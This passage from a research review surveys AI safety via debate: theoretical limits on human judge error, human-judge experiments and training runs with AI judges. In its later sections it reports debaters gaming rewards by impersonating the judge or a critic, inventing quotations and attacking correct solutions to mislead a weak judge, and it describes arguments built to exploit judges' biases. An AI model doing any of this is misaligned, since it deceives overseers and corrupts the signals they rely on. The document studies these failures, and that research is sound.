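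The single-prover protocols use a narrow set of questions, those that arise in one computation. The robustness condition of Chen and colleagues, which lets a verifier catch a cheating prover by sampling, also gives some protection against the judge's errors. If the computation uses a fixed list of questions, people can be systematically wrong about a fraction ε of them without changing the result. Guan and colleagues used computations of this kind in their tests. These take a majority vote over many random partial views of an image, so a few misread views make no difference.

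The robustness condition protects the output from the judge's errors, but random slips can still make the verifier reject an honest prover when it compares the prover's record with the judge's answers. With ε at 1 per cent, the basic protocol checks 200 answers. If the judge slips on 2 per cent of answers and one mismatch is enough for rejection, the verifier rejects an honest prover 98 per cent of the time.

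### Bounds on each human check

A proof can instead include the chance that the human makes a mistake. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does this for a person who questions a single AI system, with no second debater, about a claim that is true or false regardless of what the person believes. For each check, the theorems use *q*, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and *c*, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

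If every botched check passes, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), written *q̄*. The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by *q̄* after every pass. The review ends in rejection if a check fails and in acceptance if the score reaches 1/δ. Whatever the AI system says, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ. This is because the expected score for a false claim never rises from one check to the next. A score that starts at 1 and has this property reaches 20, for example, with probability at most 1/20.

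A true claim is accepted only if it passes every check. If the AI system answers adequately with probability at least *a* each time, the claim passes *K* checks with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*. Adding checks therefore makes it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but more likely that a true one is rejected. In one illustration, *q* is 0.2, and *c* starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check as the person tires. Two to eleven checks then keep false acceptance below 10 per cent and wrongful rejection below 20 per cent.

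Guarantees are harder to get when the list of requirements is long. Suppose someone checks a conference schedule for clashes by drawing one of 100 requirements at random each time. A schedule with a single clash passes a correct check 99 per cent of the time. If the person is right nine times in ten, *q̄* is 0.991, and accepting with δ = 0.05 takes 332 passes. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule survives is then at most 0.9³³², which is practically zero. To guarantee that a correct schedule is accepted 90 per cent of the time, the person could make only about one mistake in 2,800 checks. The sampling protocol magnifies mistakes in the same way.

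A better check helps more than a longer review. Freivalds' test checks whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B without multiplying A and B together. A person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same list. A wrong C passes at most half the time. With the paper's assumed figures, five such tests accept a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a correct one at least 91 per cent of the time. If the person spends the same total effort multiplying the matrices directly, they accept a wrong product at most 6.2 per cent of the time, because they may make a mistake in the long calculation. The comparison depends on how hard each task is for a person. Halving the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication lowers its bound to 3.4 per cent, which meets the paper's target of 5 per cent.

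In the schedule example, the person writes the list of requirements before the dialogue and draws from it at random, so the AI system cannot change which questions come up. This avoids the gap between natural and induced distributions. The person may also ask follow-up questions, provided that a fixed share of the checks remains random. But the AI system still controls how it presents the records, and *c* must hold for every question and every possible answer, including accurate answers that make the check harder. An average success rate cannot establish this. If people always misread one kind of requirement, *c* is zero for it and the guarantee fails. The theorems allow for occasional mistakes but not systematic ones. Nobody has yet measured *c* on people using these protocols.

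### A careful judge with limited patience

Judges can also reach the wrong verdict without misjudging any evidence, because the debate ends before they have seen enough. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a simple model called feature debate. A world consists of many features, and each debater reveals one true feature per turn for *N* turns. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on the revealed features, but ignores that the debaters chose them strategically. A debater's score depends on how close their answer is to the judge's final belief.

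If the right answer depends on at most *N* features, an honest debater can reveal all of them, and the debate favours the truth. In the worst case, one more relevant feature can make the error as large as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if ten bolts are sound. All ten are, but the judge initially gives each an even chance. With five turns, the honest debater can show that five are sound, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 32.

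On other questions, the judge stays undecided or keeps changing their mind until the last relevant feature appears. A debater can also reveal a feature that looks like a fatal problem, forcing the opponent to spend a turn revealing the feature that resolves it. With enough such distractions, the judge runs out of patience before hearing the main evidence.

Independent evidence is easier to analyse because each piece multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, regardless of order. Both debaters present their strongest evidence first. The true answer can still lose if its support consists of many weak pieces. Suppose the odds start even, ten pieces of evidence each double the odds in favour of the true answer, and three pieces each divide them by four. All the evidence together gives odds of 16 to 1 for the true answer. After three turns each, the judge has seen only three of the ten supporting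 pieces but all three opposing ones, and the odds are 8 to 1 against the true answer.

Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the true answers. In their model, whoever speaks last has an advantage. If optimal answers range from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on who speaks last, at least one of them must be 0.2 or more from the truth. A large change in the debaters' scores when they swap places therefore suggests that the debate does not reliably lead to the truth. The test can miss errors that do not depend on the speaking order, such as a false belief the judge held from the start. Kovařík and Carey warn that their worst cases might become the norm with a biased judge.

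Feature debate leaves out the high-level claims that the other protocols rely on. If Alice could claim that all ten bolts are sound and Bob had to name a faulty one, the judge would need to inspect only that bolt. Kovařík and Carey expected such claims to be critical to the success of debate. Better rules can therefore make up for a judge's limited patience, but they need a separate assumption about the judge's accuracy.

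### What takes the place of a perfect judge

| Result | Assumption about the judge | Errors outside the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 protocol for varying answers | Answers are independent draws with a stable probability for each question | Shared errors that make M(H) itself false |
| Chen and colleagues, robust computations | Few enough answers are wrong to leave the output unchanged | Too many wrong answers in one computation, or slips during the check |
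| Irving, Bob's right of rejection | At most a fraction ε of answers are wrong, in unknown places | A higher error rate on μ, or errors too irregular for an efficient Bob to describe |
| *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | The person carries out every check correctly with probability at least *c* | Any kind of check that people regularly get wrong |
| Kovařík and Carey, feature debate | The judge updates correctly on each feature but can hear only 2*N* of them | False prior beliefs and misread evidence |

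Only Irving's proposal is designed to correct systematic errors when nobody knows where they occur, and it has no efficient protocol yet. Its assumption also depends on how often people err on the questions debaters would choose, which only experiments can measure.

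## Experiments with human judges

Since 2022, several research groups have measured how often people pick the right side in a debate. The results range from near chance to 88 per cent. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the task, what the judges could check, and what the researchers compared debate with.

### How the experiments work

Debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot answer alone, but researchers can only score a judge on questions whose answers they know. The usual compromise is sandwiching, in which a non-expert tries to reach the right answer with help from a more capable AI system, and researchers compare the result with a human expert's answer.

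Experiments often simulate a gap in expertise by giving the debaters a long text that the judge has not read. In the setup described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the text is a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters can show the judge quotations that the system has verified, so the judge has some evidence that neither side could have made up.

The researchers can compare debate with judging without help or with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 per cent. Consultancy imitates ordinary training on human feedback, where a model presents an answer and a person rates it.

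### Stories the judge has not read

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the first of these studies, found no benefit from debate. Fourteen writers read stories of about 5,000 words and wrote short arguments for a right or a wrong answer, with supporting quotations. The 194 judges, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

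The two arguments in that study did not respond to each other, so the researchers suspected that debate might need rebuttals. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) by adding a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about as well without any arguments as they did with them.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result with the same kind of question. The judges could not see the story, and the debaters included members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. They did better in debates with these human debaters than with less skilled AI debaters, but worse in consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*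 notes that many of the errors in consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage the other side left out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges who had not read the story the questions were about chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.

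These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and well-chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one who is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues compared debate with giving the judge no information about the story, so any true quotation in the debate gave the judge new information. Debate can therefore be a good way to get information out of a hidden text and still add little once the judge has the relevant passages.

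The short time limit is a less likely explanation, at least within the range that Parrish and colleagues tried. In pilot tests, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave practically the same accuracy. None of these studies tested whether an hour would have made a difference.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually have some knowledge of a question already, and they may favour the side that agrees with what they believe. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. They gave an answer before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems had reference sources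 to cite, and judges could ask them questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with an assigned position and three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 participants were divided among five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, each person answered a question, read one finished debate and answered again.

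| Study and condition | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

In both studies, judges improved after debates and not after consultancies. In the COVID-19 study, the difference came mainly from judges with mainstream views. Consultancy with a single adviser reduced their accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent, while debate raised it from 64 to 71 per cent. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 per cent of consultancies and 9 per cent of debates. Sceptical judges improved under both methods, and debate's advantage of 4.7 percentage points in this group was not statistically significant.

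Carro and colleagues report a larger gain, but it is harder to interpret. Their debate group began below chance, at 41 per cent, ten points behind the consultancy group. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50 per cent. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that size the final score of 57.6 per cent is still compatible with guessing. Better evidence comes from a second group, who read a debate before discussing it with others. When the researchers pooled the two groups, about 61 per cent of the answers after the debate were right, clearly better than chance.

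Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a different question on the same topic as the debate. For example, someone who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners then answered a question about a supersonic crash. After the debate, these judges were about as accurate as those who answered the debated question. The researchers take this as a sign that people had revised their general view of the topic. However, the data are consistent with a difference of 13 to 15 points either way, and the result was not significantly above chance.

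Judges in the COVID-19 study ended up more accurate, perhaps because they started with more knowledge, could ask questions, and saw arguments with citations. The studies differed in all three ways, so their results can't show which mattered. Weaker AI models that judged the same debates as Carro's participants mostly did not improve. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the models probably already knew many of the facts.

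### Arguments that exploit the judge's biases

A trained debater would look for whatever wins, including habits of judgement that have nothing to do with the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four such habits with detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of these biases:

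- anchoring, the tendency to stick with the information one hears first
- verbosity bias, a preference for longer arguments
- fallacy oversight, the failure to notice faulty reasoning
- pro-jargon bias, a tendency to trust technical language

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. Across all four biases, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

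This is a shift towards the rewritten side rather than a fall in accuracy, because the researchers rewrote the honest side as often as the dishonest one. Accuracy would drop by roughly 8.6 points if only dishonest debaters used such techniques, and rise by about as much if only honest debaters did. In training, both sides could learn them, and the effects might partly cancel out.

The opponent could not respond to the manipulations because the researchers regenerated only the manipulated side's turns. Its rebuttals still answered the original argument and could not point out the new fallacy or needless jargon, which debate relies on the opponent to expose. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect on people of selected manipulations that nobody challenges.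 A live opponent might reduce this effect, but a debater trained against human judges might find stronger manipulations.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Kovařík and Carey had suggested that a large effect of speaking order is a warning sign, although in their model the advantage goes to whoever speaks last. The honest side always spoke first in two of the study's four stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because the first two stories were easier to judge.

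Averaged over the two orders, judges were right only about 52 per cent of the time, far below the 84 and 88 per cent in the reading studies. In both kinds of experiment, the debaters knew a story that the judge had not read. The kind of question probably explains much of the gap. For a reading-comprehension question, a passage in the text often comes close to settling the answer. The detective stories allow competing interpretations of the same facts, and the researchers chose the innocent person whom readers most suspected as the second suspect. The judges also could not ask questions.

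The judges' written reasons support this explanation. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others who gave reasons. This is only a correlation, since the stories with clear physical evidence may have been the easy ones. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side also voted for it less often than other participants (48 against 63 per cent). This finding needs the same caution, because the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

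### An adviser who is usually right

Half the answers in a consultancy are wrong, but people who use a good AI system know that it is usually right, so they may stop checking its answers. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated which of two answers was right. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

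GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. People with the list scored 73 per cent and people without it 74 per cent, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts looked at the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

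An earlier experiment by the same team resembled debate more closely. Its 192 participants answered difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw an argument for each of the two possible answers. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who only chatted with it scored 69 per cent, significantly worse than the model, and people who also saw the arguments scored 73 per cent, not significantly different from the model. The team did not test debates with several turns.

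Recchia and colleagues conclude that oversight methods should have to beat a model that chooses its own answer and is usually right. They knew of no published test in which a method had done so with human judges and a leading model. This choice of comparison matters in the COVID-19 study, whose published figures imply that judges were right 84 per cent of the time when the single adviser was right and 37 per cent when the adviser was wrong. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right 75 per cent of the time, they would be right about 72 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 70 per cent they reached with debate. Judges would be equally accurate under the two methods if the adviser were right about 70 per cent of the time.

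Debate can still give a model a stronger reason to be honest in training, even where people who only want an answer would do as well to ask a good model. In training, the judge's verdict is the reward, so what matters is how much more often a model is rewarded for telling the truth than for arguing something false. In the same figures, judges sided with the single adviser 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and 63 per cent when the adviser was wrong, so telling the truth raised the chance of reward by 21 percentage points. In the debates, the true side won 70 per cent of the time and the false side 30 per cent, a difference of 40 points.

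### What the judges had to work with

Barnes left open whether a human judge decides correctly when the debate provides what they need to do so. Researchers have given judges quotations, web access, a few minutes, some practice, the chance to ask questions, or other judges alongside them. Only some of these experiments varied one aid while keeping the rest the same.

| Aid | Comparison | Result |
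| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotations from the source | Parrish and colleagues, story with and without them | More accurate with quotations |
| More time | Parrish and colleagues, 60 to 120 seconds | Practically no difference |
| Practice with feedback | Parrish and colleagues, first and last ten tasks | About 4 points better |
| Advice on what to research | Recchia and colleagues, with and without | 73% with advice, 74% without |
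| Majority vote after a debate | Carro and colleagues, before and after the debate | From 43.1% to 62.5% |
| Discussion after a debate | Carro and colleagues, before and after the discussion | From 63.0% to 62.2% |

The evidence is clearest for quotations. In the reading studies, someone who knew the story had already found the relevant part. Web access gave people far more material, but they had to find the relevant part themselves, often in a field they did not understand.

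The improvement in the voting row comes from the debate and the vote together. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had judged individually, then counted each group's votes. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the highest accuracy in the human part of the study, 65.3 per cent. Individuals in the pooled data were right about 61 per cent of the time, so the vote itself added little. If three people each have an independent 61 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 66 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to show whether shared errors lowered the groups' accuracy.

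People who discussed a debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, were as accurate afterwards as before. When people discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, their accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent, which could easily be chance.

It may be easier to get information from judges' confidence. When Carro and colleagues kept only the answers in which judges were at least 75 per cent confident, accuracy rose from 61 to 74 per cent. At a threshold of 85 per cent, accuracy was 75 per cent, but only 28 per cent of the answers remained. Developers could train on the confident verdicts and discard the rest, if enough would remain. They could not take the stated confidence literally, since judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were wrong a quarter of the time. Rahman and colleagues also found overconfidence, especially above 80 per cent,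 although judges were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies.

No good test yet exists of whether questioning the debaters helps judges. Judges in the COVID-19 study could ask questions in both debates and consultancies, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of questioning. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from an older experiment in which people questioned a single model about factual matters. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. People probably ask more when a problem is hard, so this need not mean that questions do harm. The team suspects that participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise trusted the model.

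### How far a measured error rate reaches

These studies measured error rates for particular people, questions and debaters. After a debate, judges were wrong 12 per cent of the time in the best case and nearly half the time in the worst. The theorems depend on the error rate on leaf questions, whereas judges in these experiments weighed the whole exchange. Leaf questions should be easier, but none of the experiments measured how often people get them wrong.

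In the worst case, the sampling protocol with ρ = 4 and three levels tolerates an error rate of about 1.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that judges' error rate is below that level, researchers would need about 200 independent answers, all correct. They would need another 200 for each kind of question on which people might be systematically wrong. With ten levels, the tolerated error rate falls to about one in a million, and the number of answers needed rises to about three million. A study with a few hundred participants can therefore show that judges are too unreliable, but it cannot show that they are reliable enough for a deep debate.

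Even a large study would measure errors on the questions its designers chose, not the error rate ε on the induced distribution. The debaters in these experiments had not trained against the people who judged them. Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use and did not study whether models would discover them on their own. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results describe average cases and not the worst claims a debater could find.

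Questions that nobody can check are harder still. *Empirical Progress on Debate* justifies sandwiching by arguing that if debate raises non-experts to the level of experts, that is evidence that it would raise experts to correct judgements beyond their own level. This assumes that an expert facing a much stronger AI system is in a similar position to a person who has not read a story. That person can understand any passage once somebody quotes it, but an expert may lack the concepts to understand the decisive evidence even when it is quoted. Studies with specialised topics test this assumption better than studies with stories, and so far they report lower accuracy.

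Questions with known answers can still help check a working system. Developers could mix them in with the other questions and watch whether the judge's verdicts on them become less accurate as the debaters improve. A decline would be a clear warning, but a steady score would be weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, since debaters might recognise the test questions or exploit errors that the judge makes only on the others.

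### The case for cognitive science

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argue that work on the judge belongs to the sciences that study how people think. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that AI training depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing data to auditing the finished system. They find it striking how little anyone has studied the cognitive and social properties of those judgements. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-dependent judgement, disputed values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and difficulty verifying work beyond one's expertise.

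A proposal for a 2026 workshop, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), cites decades of research on systematic distortions in human choice. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, an arbitrary number can shift their estimates, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. The organisers say that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements about open-ended text, the kind used in AI training. The participants who accepted GPT-4's answer because they had found nothing against it seem to have stopped searching too early.

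AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, addresses how to collect and combine human judges' answers so that training rewards good work despite the judges' flaws. One question is whether judges should spend more time on each case when that means judging fewer cases. Earlier research suggests that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions. Other questions are whether non-experts can judge an AI system's reliability from its manner, as they sometimes can with human experts, and whether people given AI assistants ignore them or follow them too readily.

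The argument is strong for errors that come from the judge. The experiments support it, because prior beliefs, a trusted adviser and the style of an argument all affected verdicts. The claim that alignment is "largely" a human problem goes further than this evidence, because better judging would not help against obfuscated arguments or against a model that avoids certain arguments during training. Cognitive science can help most with the assumption that people answer the leaf questions correctly.

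Several of the protocols have not yet been tested with human judges in controlled experiments. According to AISI, recent experiments with human debaters have not used cross-examination, partly because a person cannot be returned to an earlier state of mind. This obstacle does not apply to AI debaters. The agenda calls for a first test of prover-estimator debate with human participants, and for experiments that make small changes to a debate and record how often the verdict changes.

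## Experiments with AI judges and trained debaters

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can supply. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) describes a small training run in which two copies of a model hold 512 debates at each of 100 steps. At the pace of the COVID-19 study, about 11 minutes per debate, people would need some 9,400 hours to judge all 51,200 debates, or about five years of full-time work. The researchers put the cost of a run with a language model as the judge at about $250.

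In a working system, the judge model would imitate people. Wells and colleagues expect developers to fine-tune it (train an existing model further) on a necessarily small set of human verdicts. In most experiments, however, the judge is just a weaker model than the debaters, with no training to imitate people, and researchers use it to study how a weak judge handles strong arguments.

Using a model to imitate human judges adds the assumption that it will keep predicting their verdicts correctly as the debaters improve. The human verdicts it learns from concern older debates, and training rewards debaters for finding arguments that those debates did not contain. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from two of the reading studies. Before fine-tuning, the model sided with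 a single adviser 72 per cent of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. Afterwards it was more accurate and better calibrated, but it sided with a new, smaller adviser model only 36 per cent of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the new adviser argued badly or the judge distrusted a style that was missing from its examples.

### Debates between prompted models

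In the simplest experiments, existing models are told to debate but are not trained on the verdicts. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this with nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and code. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets when the consultant, a single adviser, had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate was clearly better than a judge answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On the other questions, it helped a little or not at all.

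Two years later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results on tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see. A proposer writes a program or solves a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees, and the two exchange rebuttals. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In one baseline, called consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In the other, the judge sees only the solution. Consultancy is a fairer comparison here than when answers are assigned, because the proposer always argues for its own answer.

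The same researchers added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Debate without rebuttals | Consultancy | Solution only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
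| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
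| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

A commenter objected that macro-F1 can favour debate, because a judge who agrees with nearly everything scores lower on it than one who guesses evenly. Elasky and colleagues therefore also reported balanced accuracy, on which any kind of guessing scores 50 per cent. By that measure, debate beat consultancy by 6 to 14 percentage points in five of the eight rows, and the other three differences could be due to chance.

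Debate clearly beats showing the judge the bare solution (last column) in only four rows. In the gpt-oss mathematics row, debate scores well above consultancy but no higher than the bare solution, because the proposer's defence of its own work made the judge worse and the critic only reversed that effect.

Rebuttals added at most 0.02 in any row and subtracted 0.05 in one. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, which the judge often seems to have accepted without checking. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. The critic was also free to agree, so this arrangement, which the commenter called "a scaffolded grader", tests the value of a good second opinion rather than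 a zero-sum game.

### Model judges and people on the same topics

Carro and colleagues gave model judges the same topics as their human participants, whose accuracy rose after a debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. There were 200 debates, so if each model judged each debate once, each change amounts to about a dozen verdicts. In most of the other settings, the models did not improve as the people had.

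These models would have predicted the human results poorly, but they already knew most of the answers and had not been trained to imitate the participants. The comparison is therefore evidence against using an off-the-shelf model in place of people who know little about a topic. It does not show how well a model fine-tuned on such people's verdicts would do.

A test of imitation would have to compare individual verdicts, because a model and a person can each get 60 per cent of two-choice questions right yet agree on only 20 per cent of them. There is some indirect evidence that models and people share weaknesses, since the manipulated debates that Liu and colleagues selected because they swayed AI judges also swayed people. But the experiment did not include manipulations that had failed to sway the models, so it is unclear how much this selection contributed to the effect on people.

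Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, and neither voting nor discussion significantly improved accuracy. When copies of one model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the correct minority was more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. Copies of one model probably share many systematic errors.

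### What debaters learn from the verdicts

Experiments with prompted models can't test whether training leads to honest play. A prompted debater argues as its earlier training taught it to, and has had no chance to learn what persuades this particular judge. As Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024, the theorems guarantee accurate supervision only once training has converged. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight, which has mostly focused on what answers a debate can certify.

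Arnesen and colleagues report that when Anthropic (2023) trained debaters through self-play, in which copies of a model compete with each other, the judge's accuracy did not improve significantly. They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates about stories that the judge could not read. Their judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the model before this training. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge produced no such gain. The debaters learned to quote the story almost twice as much, while the adviser quoted less and repeated itself.

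Refutation, the main reason to expect debate to work, seems to have played no part in the results. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent when it read arguments from two opposing speakers who never saw each other's. Single-turn debates, which left no room for replies, were as easy to judge as two-turn debates. The researchers also assigned each debater its answer, so the experiment could not show whether a model learns to choose the true answer.

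Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its own solution. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a weaker Llama model as the judge, and the proposer's solutions improved in accuracy more than they did with consultancy. But the critic also learned to mislead the judge by calling correct solutions incomplete in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. When the critic had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. This is an extreme case of the last speaker's advantage that Kovařík and Carey had derived. The results come from a single run of each kind, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline.

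*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test so far. Reward hacking means learning to earn a reward without doing the task well, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from a model's verdicts instead of a person's. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved a hard mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. The researchers knew the answers but used them only for measurement.

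Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without him, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The stability matters more in practice than the small two-point gain, because developers who lack the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

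Debate did this only with a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. Without one, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers think that with current models and protocols, debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because training rewarded him for attacking them. The same pressure can also favour honesty. When a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode it, and she reached about the usual accuracy.

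Rebuttals helped in this study when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Letting Alice answer Bob then raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. Even when the rebuttal helped, Bob invented quotations and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters.

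### What carries over to a human judge

These training experiments measured the judge's accuracy on arguments from debaters trained against that same judge, which the human studies could not do. The theorems require an error rate on this induced distribution of arguments. The Gemini judge's accuracy on it fell sharply without an opponent, but not with one. This result covers one judge and one kind of task, and none of the three studies had people judge the trained debaters.

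Some of the tricks would probably fail on people, such as a solution that announces "The judge is convinced". Long, confident criticism is more likely to mislead them. Arnesen and colleagues tested how well the arguments persuaded a second judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. Debate training therefore seems to have produced arguments that persuade more generally, but both judges came from OpenAI, and an argument can persuade many judges without being sound.

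Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so a person facing a much stronger system might fail in other ways. Testing this with human judges is practical because it takes far fewer verdicts than training does. At 11 minutes per debate, people could judge 300 debates from each of several stages of training in 55 hours per stage. If their accuracy fell while the learned judge's held steady, the learned judge would no longer be a safe guide to human judgment.

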